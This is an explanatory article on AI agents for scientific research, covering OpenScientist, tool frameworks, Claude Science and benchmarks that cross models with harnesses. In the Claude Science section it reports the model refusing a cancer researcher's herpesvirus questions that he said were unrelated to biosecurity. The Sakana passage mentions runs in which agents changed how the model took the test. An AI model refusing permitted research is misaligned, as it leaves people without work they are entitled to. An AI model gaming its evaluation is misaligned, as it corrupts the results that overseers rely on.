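According to the preprint's abstract, OpenScientist finished in minutes what would otherwise take people weeks to months. For SEABIRD, Scripps AI Enablement's *OpenScientist* reports that the agent took about 40 minutes, human analysts about two hours and the original work several weeks. The two-hour figure is probably the fairer comparison, and by that measure the agent was about three times as fast. But ten 40-minute runs would take almost seven hours, not counting the time experts spent finding mistakes and revising the prompt.

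The larger savings are estimates by domain scientists. The Nvidia blog post *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery* (Costa, 2026) extends them to a possible million hours saved a year across more than 200 research groups. These groups belong to the network of C-BRAIN, a dementia research consortium that backs OpenScientist and works with Nvidia. For 200 groups, that is 5,000 hours each, or the work of roughly two and a half full-time researchers. No case study measured a saving of that size.

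A typical run cost less than $10, so running an analysis ten times to check the result would cost less than $100 in computing. Paying an expert to compare the runs would probably cost more. The analyses started from finished datasets, so the agent saved none of the time spent recruiting patients, scanning brains or measuring proteins.

### What makes a general agent biomedical

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a general model, so OpenScientist's specialisation comes from the material around it. Some skills cover general research tasks, such as forming and ranking hypotheses and deciding when to stop. Others explain how to work with particular kinds of data, such as gene activity or protein structures. Scientists can add skills without changing the main program. K-Dense's *Scientific Agent Skills* appears to be a later version of the collection OpenScientist uses. It lists 142 skills and more than 100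 databases, and works with Codex and Cursor as well as Claude Code.

An agent decides which skill to load largely from a short description. KBase is a biology platform with its own AI co-scientist, and its *Skills* includes a skill for querying the platform's databases. According to the description, the agent should use this skill when someone asks about subjects such as genome statistics or gene clusters. The agent may load a skill for the wrong question if the description is too broad, or never find the skill if the description is too narrow.

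Alongside the skills, connectors link the agent to databases and programs. The agent must also handle data formats correctly. A file of single-cell measurements, for example, contains separate tables for cells, genes and readings, and an agent that joins them wrongly can produce a plausible but meaningless chart. The remaining part is checks on the agent's work. OpenScientist logs its code and findings so that people can inspect them, while Biomni, another biology agent, has a second copy of Claude 4 Sonnet judge each intermediate step. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni outperformed the same model working alone or with access to research literature, so the additions can help.

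*From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) describes ToolUniverse, a Harvard framework that provides a common interface to more than 600 databases, simulators and specialised models. A model uses the interface through two basic operations. Tool Finder searches for a suitable tool using keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model. Tool Caller checks the request's format, runs the tool and returns the result in a standard structure. ToolUniverse builds on MCP by adding rules for combining many tools and handling scientific data. Because the interface stays the same, researchers can swap the base model and compare the results.

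In one demonstration, Gemini-CLI, Google's coding agent, used ToolUniverse to look for a safer and more effective alternative to lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. The agent identified the enzyme that lovastatin blocks and retrieved molecules similar to lovastatin from ChEMBL, a chemical database. It ranked dozens of them using one model that predicts how tightly a molecule binds and another that predicts how the body absorbs and processes it. The strong candidates included pravastatin, an existing drug with fewer effects outside the liver, and a less familiar molecule for which a later search found a patent covering cardiovascular use. Recovering pravastatin is a useful check, although information about the drug was probably in the base model's training data. The other molecule's predicted advantages still need to be tested in the laboratory.

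### How a tool error becomes a finding

A standard interface can reject a request with a missing field, but it can't check whether the tool suits the question. If an agent sends gene-activity counts to a statistical test designed for another kind of data, the test will still return a p-value. Roberts and colleagues found such errors in the skills themselves. Some treated RNA counts inappropriately, and others interpreted metabolite ratios as measures of reaction rates. A faulty skill is worse than a single error because every agent that loads it may repeat the mistake.

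An agent can also choose the right tool and misread its output. Such an error may be hard to notice, as the blank cells in SEABIRD show. Suppose a marker correctly ranks a person with amyloid above one without it 90% of the time. A study has 100 people without amyloid, and the agent also counts 25 unscanned people as amyloid-free, though ten of them have amyloid. The marker can't separate those ten from the other people with amyloid, so in those comparisons its ranking matches the labels only half the time. Its measured accuracy falls from 0.90 to (115 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50) / 125, or about 0.87, which still looks like an ordinary result for a decent blood test.

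OpenScientist writes its final report from saved summaries and doesn't return to the data, so a mistake in an early summary can reach the conclusion, but the report may not include the step that produced it. The system also doesn't correct for the number of statistical tests it runs across rounds. If an agent ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold on data with no real effects, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰).

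Specialised models add another risk, because their answers may not depend on the data the agent supplies. In October 2026 the Zitnik Lab announced BioMirage, a set of four tests that show which inputs affect a biological reasoning model's predictions. The lab found that such models often don't use their biological inputs. A builder can roughly check for this by replacing a patient's data with someone else's and seeing whether the answer changes.

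### When the supplier sells a rival

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic, which supplies OpenScientist's coding agent and base model, launched its own research product, Claude Science. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), describes it as an app that combines researchers' usual tools and produces results they can audit. It connects to more than 60 scientific databases, and a separate agent checks citations and calculations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers*. The app runs on the user's own computer or a remote cluster and sends Claude only the context it needs. Other suppliers are also releasing research products. In April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery, as Poltorak's *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science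 will help* (2026) notes.

For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had used the new app, at least two of them with early access from Anthropic. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer, said its suggestions for the next analysis often included his own top three and a couple he hadn't considered. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used it for literature reviews and liked being able to trace each fact to its source. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, found its steps more transparent than those of ordinary Claude. Early testers had asked for a button that makes the app re-examine its output sceptically, and Francis said it noticeably improved accuracy.

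They also had specific complaints. Claude refused to answer some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its biosecurity rules, although he said the work had nothing to do with biosecurity. Lecoq found occasional mistakes, and the app couldn't read papers behind paywalls. He also wanted it to judge the quality of studies better instead of mainly counting how many support a claim. All three planned to keep using it. Three interviews can't establish how accurate the app is, but they show that it does much of what OpenScientist offers, and the supplier's own engineers work on it.

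An independent builder will struggle to compete on the number of connectors, because Claude Science accepts outside tools as skills or connectors and anyone can install K-Dense's collection in Claude Code. A supplier also controls the price of its model, which subjects the model refuses and whether a rival can keep using it. OpenScientist could run into the same refusals as Francis whenever it uses Claude.

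Control over the model and the data is a stronger reason to build independently. OpenScientist's code is free to inspect and change, while *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) lists the earlier science systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as closed. A hospital that installs OpenScientist on its own servers can still send patient data outside through calls to an external model. The journal version describes a setup that prevents this by running open-source models without a connection to outside networks. But the preprint's results all come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a hospital would have to test the replacement model on its own tasks.

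C-BRAIN can also offer material that a general supplier may not have, including unpublished findings and negative results from its 18 member institutions. Its researchers know that an empty scan field doesn't mean a healthy brain, and they can write that rule into a skill or a test. It is harder to tell how much the rest of OpenScientist adds, because the four detailed case studies in the preprint compare its results with human analyses, published models or other datasets, but not with the results of Claude Code on the same task without the added skills and loop.

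## Experiments that separate the model from the harness

Comparing OpenScientist with plain Claude Code would show what the added loop and skills contribute. Because both setups would use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the comparison would not show how much each of those contributes to the remaining performance. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the model while keeping the harness, and then do the reverse. The share of the difference in scores that the harness explains ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the study.

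### The crossed design

In a crossed experiment, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. Each score is then a sum of four parts:

- score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average score across the harnesses minus the overall average. The harness effect is a harness's average score across the models minus the overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pairing scores than the sum of the overall average and these two effects. If a harness raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, its average effect is zero and the whole change is interaction.

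*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites four scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software faults for agents to repair.

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 46% | 12% | 29% |
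| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

Switching from SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist lowers each model's score by 34 points. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 lowers the score by 22 points in either harness, so the interaction is zero. Each harness's average is 17 points from the overall average, and each model's average is 11 points from it. The harness therefore accounts for 17² / (17² + 11²), or about 70%, of the variance among the four scores, and the model accounts for the other 30%.

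The exact zero is partly luck. On 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true interaction could easily be ten points in either direction. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points between the same two harnesses. SWE-Agent specialises in repairing software, while HAL Generalist has to handle many kinds of task, so two harnesses designed for the same job would probably differ less.

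### Three models on scientific tasks

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, came to the opposite conclusion after more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the programming interface picks out the tool's name and arguments and passes them to the harness. Both harnesses used the same tools, scoring and limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

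The tasks came from eight domains. In four, the agent follows a known procedure to simulate molecules, build catalyst surfaces, predict material properties or operate an atomic force microscope. In three others, it must form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which ions are in a solution, or work out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements. Planning a chemical synthesis falls between these two types. In the ion task, the agent adds reagents to a simulated solution and looks for colours and precipitates, and it can't repeat tests freely because the sample is small.

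Success depended heavily on the domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the catalyst surface correctly every time in both harnesses, but on the hardest version of the ion task it scored 28% with ReAct and 22% with tool calling.

To find out what drove the scores, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model a set of questions on every domain, some about facts and some about reasoning. They estimated ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

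- P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. They then fitted a regression to predict success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the task's domain and difficulty, the harness, and the length of the tool descriptions.

The abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the harness. In the body of the paper, the 41.4% is for estimated reasoning ability alone, and domain and difficulty together account for another 30.1%. An appendix gives 45.2% for the model as a whole, including its knowledge. Reasoning ability is hard to separate from model quality because there were only three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or tied for first on the reasoning questions in every domain. If its training also made it better at using tools,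 the regression would attribute some of that advantage to reasoning.

A more serious problem with the 1.5% figure is that the regression gives each harness one average effect, with no term for a harness that suits one model better than another. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of the regression, and none includes such a term. Their published scores suggest that the term would have mattered. The table averages those scores over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, weighting each equally.

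| | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

The harness made little difference to the first two models but a large one to GPT-OSS-120B, which scored zero on the surface-building task with ReAct and 100% with tool calling. GPT-4o scored 18 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B in one harness and more than ten points lower in the other. Formatting errors probably explain much of this. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses, such as invalid tool arguments or missing closing tags, in 41% of its traces, and neither harness had a step to repair them.

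The model accounts for most of the variance in these six averages (77%), followed by the interaction between model and harness (18%) and the harness alone (5%). But a builder who paired GPT-OSS-120B with ReAct would lose nearly all of the model's performance.

Both harnesses were also minimal. They kept a simple running history and had no planner, no retrieval and no division of work among agents. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show what minimal harnesses can achieve, rather than what is possible in general. A builder can't infer from a 1.5% difference between two similar harnesses how much a far more elaborate one would add.

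### How the agents used evidence

The same study examined how the agents reached their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in 626 ReAct traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments. In a second pass, it added links between steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement that used it. A program then searched the resulting graphs for good and bad patterns.

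| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | 71% |
| Evidence collected but not used | 68% |
| A hypothesis with no test | 53% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. In another, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found that a signal from three hydrogen atoms should have come from six if that molecule were correct. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

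The overall percentages are harder to interpret because a single unused result seems to be enough for a trace to count as ignoring evidence, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models, had unused evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, which solved almost nothing in ReAct. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in the domains with a known procedure, where agents did best. The 68% therefore doesn't measure how often ignored evidence led to a wrong answer.

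The annotation method may also inflate that figure. Claude was prompted to leave out links it was uncertain about, and evidence without a link counts as unused. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they appear to have judged the labels Claude had made, which is a better way to find wrong links than missing ones. Claude was also one of the models under test, so any misreading of its own reasoning could affect the comparison.

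Belief revision follows performance more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of its traces, GPT-4o in 21% and GPT-OSS-120B in 13%. These figures are uncertain, though, because another passage in the appendix cites the same table but gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

Since all these traces came from ReAct, they can't show whether a different harness would change the reasoning. A separate set of 773 traces, which experts annotated by hand, covers both ReAct and tool calling for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Most of the behaviours the experts marked varied more with the model than with the harness, but there were exceptions. For example, Claude explicitly stated a plan 240 times in ReAct and 34 times with tool calling.

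### Starting the agent partway through

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run before the agent took over. They chose tasks that the agents had solved in 20% to 80% of earlier runs. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, from either a successful or a failed run. The program re-ran each tool call, so the agent started from a real intermediate state. They ran 15 trials per condition.

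In the machine-learning domain, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate above the baseline. For the spectra and ion tasks, early steps hardly helped, and success rose sharply only when the replay was nearly complete. Late steps from a failed run cut success on those tasks to 12% or less, so an agent that inherited bad reasoning rarely recovered. This matters for orchestration layers, which pass one agent's conclusions to the next.

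According to the abstract, the reasoning failures persist even when the agent receives a nearly complete successful run. However, the experiment measured success, which improved in that condition. The improvement is also weak evidence about reasoning, because a run that lacks only its last step may already contain the answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues treat the replays as an extreme form of help from a harness and conclude that harness engineering alone cannot repair these failures. But replaying old steps is different from what a good harness adds. For instance, a harness could compare the simulated spectrum with the measured one and send the isopropyl ester back for another attempt. The study didn't test whether such checks would work.

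The agents were also unreliable over repeated runs. For the spectra and ion tasks, the probability that every run succeeds (pass^k) fell below 5% within four to six runs. The choice of tasks explains part of this. If an agent solves a task half the time and the runs are independent, it has about a 3% chance of solving it five times in a row.

### Similar models in very different harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness can matter more than the model. They limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. Their theoretical argument is that a model receives only the text the harness supplies and retains nothing else between steps. The harness therefore controls how much relevant information remains available to the model and how quickly the model receives information about an error. This is true of any agent, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because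 a stronger model also makes fewer errors and can recognise more of them from the same text.

The experiment measured the harness's effect by pairing three models with three harnesses and running each pairing twice on 100 software repair tasks. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or compression of the history. The improved harness compressed the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also made the agent check itself at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

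| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added between 8.5 and 13 points. Within each harness, the best and worst models differed by at most 5 points. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

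The design produced much of this contrast. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose the models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and built the harnesses to differ as much as possible in the features they thought important. They say the ratio isn't universal. They count six reversals of rank out of a possible nine, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The gain from the full harness is much better supported than the order of the models.

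They support the result with figures from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain almost twice the spread among the six models. Some of the other examples come from companies describing improvements to their own harnesses. Companies have little reason to publish changes that made no difference, so the collection probably overstates the typical effect.

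### An average effect of zero

All the tasks in that grid were software repairs. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tested agents on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The tasks use raw or imperfect data from published papers or experts' own projects, and the prompt doesn't prescribe a method. The group received 647 candidate tasks and rejected about 85% in quality control. The agents had no internet access, and a model judge scored their output against rubrics written by experts.

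Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Change from Codex to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.85 | 46.97 | +14.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.82 | 47.42 | +6.60 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.63 | 32.04 | −5.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.59 | 22.12 | −15.47 |

The four differences almost cancel out, so the two harnesses' average scores are less than a tenth of a point apart. The choice of harness still matters, because GLM-5.3-Flash is a close second in Claude Code and last in Codex. Reporting only the average effect would hide this. The model accounts for 47% of the variance among the eight scores, and the interaction between model and harness accounts for 53%.

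The published table has only one average for each pairing, so part of the interaction could be noise. However, three of the models each did better with one harness in all three fields (biology, chemistry and materials, and physics), which is unlikely to happen by chance. The exception, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Claude Code in physics and with Codex in the other two fields.

For the two best agents, the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's, because neither model ran in the other's harness. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.38 and Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 57.31. The judge was also Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. It wasn't told which model had produced the work, but it might still favour analyses that resemble its own, which could account for the 0.07 lead.

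### Sakana's sweep and its orchestration tests

Sakana's comparison of models and coding agents adds a third component, an orchestration layer that was the same for all the agents. Lange and colleagues ran 14 combinations of harness and model on each of five machine-learning tasks, for a total of 70 research campaigns. Codex and Claude Code ran with four models each, and two open-source harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, ran with three each. Every campaign had 20 research cycles and ended with a paper, which Sakana's automated reviewer scored.

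Newer models tended to score higher, and changing the harness made little difference when the model stayed the same. No harness was best with every model. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model suppliers' own harnesses had no consistent advantage either. Codex tied with Pi when both ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code came between OpenCode and Pi when all three ran Opus 5.

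These results agree with Ríos-García's conclusion about the model, but the measure is coarse. The reviewer reads only the finished paper, so it would miss many ways one harness might run an experiment better than another. The orchestration layer may also reduce the differences between harnesses, because it gives every agent the same rubric, evaluator and shared memory. These additions help a weak harness more than one that already has similar features.

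Lange and colleagues tested parts of the orchestration layer separately, on the task of improving a training procedure for mathematics problems. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and ran each version three times. Two parallel workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time. Four workers did no better than two, possibly because they worked on similar small improvements. Without shared memory, two workers progressed more slowly and the gap between them widened, but the final scores were not significantly different.

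The tests show that these features save time. They give weaker support to the abstract's claim that reliable scientific autonomy also depends on the orchestration layer. Only large differences in the final score would show up in three runs per version, and none of the tests compared the whole pipeline with a coding agent working alone.

Sakana also compared three agents on the same task: Claude Code running Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Pi running Kimi K3. Pi reached similar scores to Claude Code faster, and its model calls cost 75% less. These results exclude the Pi programs that had changed how the model took the test. Codex followed the prompt so strictly that it never tuned the settings after changing an algorithm, which held it back. Lange and colleagues conclude that the base model can have a significant impact, but the model and the harness changed together in this comparison.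 The savings could come from Kimi K3's price, how economically Pi uses it, or both.

### Why the answers differ

Variance shares describe a particular set of models and harnesses. They come out very differently in the four comparisons that have suitable scores.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2 models, 2 harnesses) | 30% | 70% | 0% |
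| Zhang, Xu and colleagues (3 models, 3 harnesses) | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Ríos-García and colleagues (3 models, 2 harnesses) | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues (4 models, 2 harnesses) | 47% | 0% | 53% |

The share of variance attributed to the model depends heavily on which models are compared, even within one dataset. If the study by Ríos-García and colleagues had included only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the model would account for 99% of the variance in the averages. With only GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, the model would account for 3%, the harness for 42% and the interaction between them for 55%. A builder choosing between two current models of similar quality learns little from a figure that depends on the gap between a 2024 model and a much stronger one from 2025.

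Whether ReAct or tool calling works better also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified molecules from spectra better with ReAct (42%, against 25% with tool calling, on the easier version of the task), but it predicted material properties better with tool calling (100%, against 73% with ReAct). Averaging over many domains hides effects like these, but a builder working in one field would notice them.

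The studies also varied different layers of the system. Structured tool calling and ReAct differ mainly in how the model calls a tool. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' full harness contains checks and recovery steps that another builder might put in the orchestration layer, as Sakana does with its rubrics. A small harness effect under Sakana's pipeline is therefore compatible with a large one for an agent that runs alone. None of these studies varied the model, the harness and the orchestration layer together, which would be necessary to measure the harness effect in a composed research agent.

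The size of the interaction between model and harness is the most useful result for a builder. The best harness for one model can be among the worst for another, so a builder who switches models should test the harness again.

### What a report should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is disclosed. They accept comparisons that either run all the models in a single, fully specified harness or vary the harness deliberately and report the effect.

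Some researchers would prefer everyone to adopt one standard harness. This makes scores comparable, but it favours the models that suit the standard. If Codex had been the standard in SciWorkBench, GLM-5.3-Flash would have looked like the weakest of the four models. Others expect the problem to disappear as models learn to manage their own context and recover from errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reply that automatic changes to a harness recently raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0%. This shows that the harness still matters for a strong model, but one case isn't enough to tell whether its influence is shrinking.

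A third objection is that people use the model and harness together, so separating them is artificial. This objection is reasonable for a customer who buys a finished agent. But a builder who rents the model from one company and may soon replace it needs to know which part produced the result.

The minimum experiment is a two-by-two grid with the same tasks, settings and stopping rules throughout. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how much scores vary across harnesses for each model and across models for each harness, how often the ranking reverses, and a statistic called partial eta squared:

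- η²ₚ = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

SS is the sum of squares, and the error term comes from differences between repeated runs of the same pairing. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell an interaction from noise. The statistic also tends to be too high in small grids, so it should be reported with an interval or a corrected version.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a structured description of the harness. It covers seven areas: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. For a composed research agent, a useful version would state:

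- the exact model snapshot and its reasoning setting
- the harness, its version, and how it handles malformed tool requests
- the tools and skills available, with the descriptions the model received
- how the harness shortens a long history and what it keeps in memory
- the limits on steps, time and spending, and the rules for retrying and stopping
- the checks on the agent's work, its permissions, and any points where a person intervened
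- the orchestration settings, such as the number of workers and what they share
- the evaluator, the number of runs for each pairing, the spread of the scores and the cost

Builders who use a commercial coding agent can't complete every line, because the supplier may hide some details, as OpenAI does with part of Codex's history. They can still record the product's version, the date and the full trace of each run, but only the supplier can disclose the rest.

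## Benchmarks that ask agents to rediscover published findings

Unlike a software repair, a research report can't be judged by whether it passes a set of tests. One solution is to ask an agent a question that scientists have already answered. The tester gives the agent the data and earlier literature behind a published paper, hides the paper, and scores the agent's report against a rubric based on the paper.

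### One task from data to score

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchClawBench*, applied this method to 40 tasks in ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. Experts in each field chose the papers, turned their questions into tasks and wrote weighted criteria for the text and figures. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores each criterion from 0 to 100, where 50 means that the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's. The task score is the sum of these scores (s) multiplied by their weights (w), which add up to 1:

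- score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

One task concerns graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Physicists shine a mid-infrared laser on it and measure the energy and momentum of the electrons it emits. While the laser is on, faint copies of the material's main energy band appear, shifted by the energy of one photon. The agent must show that the copies exist and explain them. It receives a task description, related papers and three data files: spectra with the laser on and off, a table of band positions, and the brightness of a copy at seven angles of the laser's polarisation.

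GPT-5.5, running in the benchmark's own harness, finished in 264 seconds for $0.99. It wrote a script that subtracted the laser-off spectrum from the laser-on spectra, measured the shift of the copies and fitted a curve to their brightness at each angle.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map showing the main band and a clear copy | 0.5 | 38 | 19 |
| A plot of the copy's brightness against polarisation angle | 0.3 | 70 | 21 |
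| An explanation involving the laser's effect on escaping electrons | 0.2 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | | | 49 |

The report scored 49, almost level with the published paper, which seems generous. To test whether each copy was shifted by one photon's energy (0.248 electronvolts), the agent subtracted that energy from the copy to locate the original band, then measured the distance between the two, which had to be 0.248. That measurement therefore gave no evidence for the shift, though the copies on either side did lead back to the same band, which is real evidence for it.

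The fitted curve was also wrong. The copy was brightest at 0°, 90° and 180°, but the type of curve the agent chose has a trough at 90° if it peaks at 0°. The fitted curve explained about 5% of the variation. The report included this figure, yet the judge gave the plot 70, well above the level of the paper. A score of 30 for the plot would have reduced the total to 37. The judge was too strict about the map, criticising it for not showing the time delay after the laser pulse, although the agent had found no measurements at separate delays in the file.

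### What an average of 21.5 means

Seven research agents attempted all 40 tasks.

| Agent | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.5 |
| EvoScientist | GPT-5.4 | 18.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 18.4 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.6 |
| ResearchClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.3 |
| ARIS Codex | GPT-5.4 | 13.6 |
| Nanobot | GPT-5.4 | 12.8 |

Claude Code's average is less than half the score for matching the paper. This average isn't a success rate, so it doesn't mean that Claude Code rediscovered a fifth of the findings. The only score above 50 was EvoScientist's 55.6 on the graphene task. Even choosing the best agent for each task after seeing the scores would raise the average to only 25.8.

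The agents' ranking is less certain than their distance from 50. Claude Code leads EvoScientist by just under 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 across the tasks, and it came first on only 12 of the 40 tasks. Some of its lead over the others probably comes from the model, because Claude Opus 4.6 also beat GPT-5.4 when both ran in the benchmark's own harness.

That harness, ResearchHarness, is a simple loop with tools for searching the web, handling files and running commands. Xu and colleagues used it to compare seventeen models, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average at 20.7. But the averages leave out tasks on which a model crashed, and Opus 4.7 completed only 35 of the 40. If crashes count as zero, it averages 18.1, close to Claude Opus 4.6 (18.4), GLM-5.1 (18.2) and Qwen3.6-Plus (18.0), so there is no clear leader. Zero is a reasonable score for judging how useful a system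 would be, because a user gets nothing from a crashed run.

Most low-scoring runs still produced a report. Across 280 agent runs, the most common problems were procedures that differed from the paper's, evidence that didn't match, and missing central findings. The reports often scored above 70 for professionalism, but that score was only weakly related to the rubric score, so a polished report is poor evidence that an agent has found the result.

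Later scores are similar. On 9 June 2026 the benchmark's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 21.1 in the same harness. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (October 2026) reports results for three research agents under four conditions each. On a task about classifying animal behaviour, the twelve scores ranged from 3.4 to 13.8, compared with 14.2 for the best agent in the original study.

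### Following failures through six stages

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole research process, because a score for the final report doesn't show where the work went wrong. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks selected from 5,878 candidate papers. The agent receives a summary of earlier work and the problem it left open, but not the paper's method or result. It then goes through six stages: planning, searching the literature, running the study, analysing the results, writing, and reviewing its own report. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a measurable target, such as the best published score.

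Eight harness-model pairs attempted each task once, producing 800 traces averaging 92 steps. Experts read a sample of complete traces and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. Failures appeared at all six stages. A separate category covers failures that spread, such as an early error that later stages build on or a goal that drifts during the run.

The stage labels record where a failure becomes visible, which may be later than where it began. Suppose an agent runs the wrong comparison and then describes the intended one in its report. The contradiction appears in the writing, but the agent made the mistake while running the study. A builder therefore can't tell from the failure counts alone which stage to fix. The traces are more useful because a builder can use them to follow the error back to the code.

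Fei and colleagues conclude that the patterns share one underlying weakness: agents don't reliably check their output against what they found, revise it when it fails the check, or question the path they took. The researchers attribute this weakness to the models because it recurred in all eight pairings of model and harness. But Claude Code ran six of the models, Codex ran only GPT-5 mini, and Gemini CLI ran only Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because no model ran in two harnesses, the effects of harness and model can't be separated in the Codex and Gemini CLI results. A crossed design, which runs the same models in each harness, could separate them.

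The weakness might also come from something all three harnesses lack, such as a required check of the report against the data. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether an orchestration layer could correct the weakness, which is the more important question for a builder.

### Tasks from unfinished projects

Researchers are more likely to ask an agent to repair a script or add a table to a draft, in a project full of old files and earlier decisions, than to write a whole paper from a clean folder. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) took 75 tasks from the recorded agent sessions of researchers they had recruited. They stopped each session at a real request, summarised the earlier instructions that still applied, and restored the project's files as they stood, including failed attempts and outdated versions. Tasks average 41 files and about 16 yes-or-no checks.

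To succeed, an agent no longer has to match a published finding, but it must do what the researcher asked without going against decisions already made. In one task, two attempts to repair a training program both got it running again. One passed all 20 checks, while the other passed 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required. A benchmark that checked only whether the program ran would have given both the same score.

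The main score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check, averaged over three rounds. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 66.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.9%, while the other five models scored below 40%. The share of individual checks passed varied by 13 points across models, compared with 40 points for whole tasks. If each task has 16 independent checks, an agent with a 97% chance of passing each check would complete about 61% of tasks, while one with a 94% chance would complete about 37%.

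Lin and colleagues also rescored the same work without the checks that depend on earlier decisions or existing files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of tasks on this easier test, but 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4% respectively on the full one. Some drop is expected, because adding checks can't raise the share of tasks that pass them all. The gap between the models is more informative, because it shows that agents that score about the same on isolated requests can differ by more than 11 points when their work has to fit the rest of the project.

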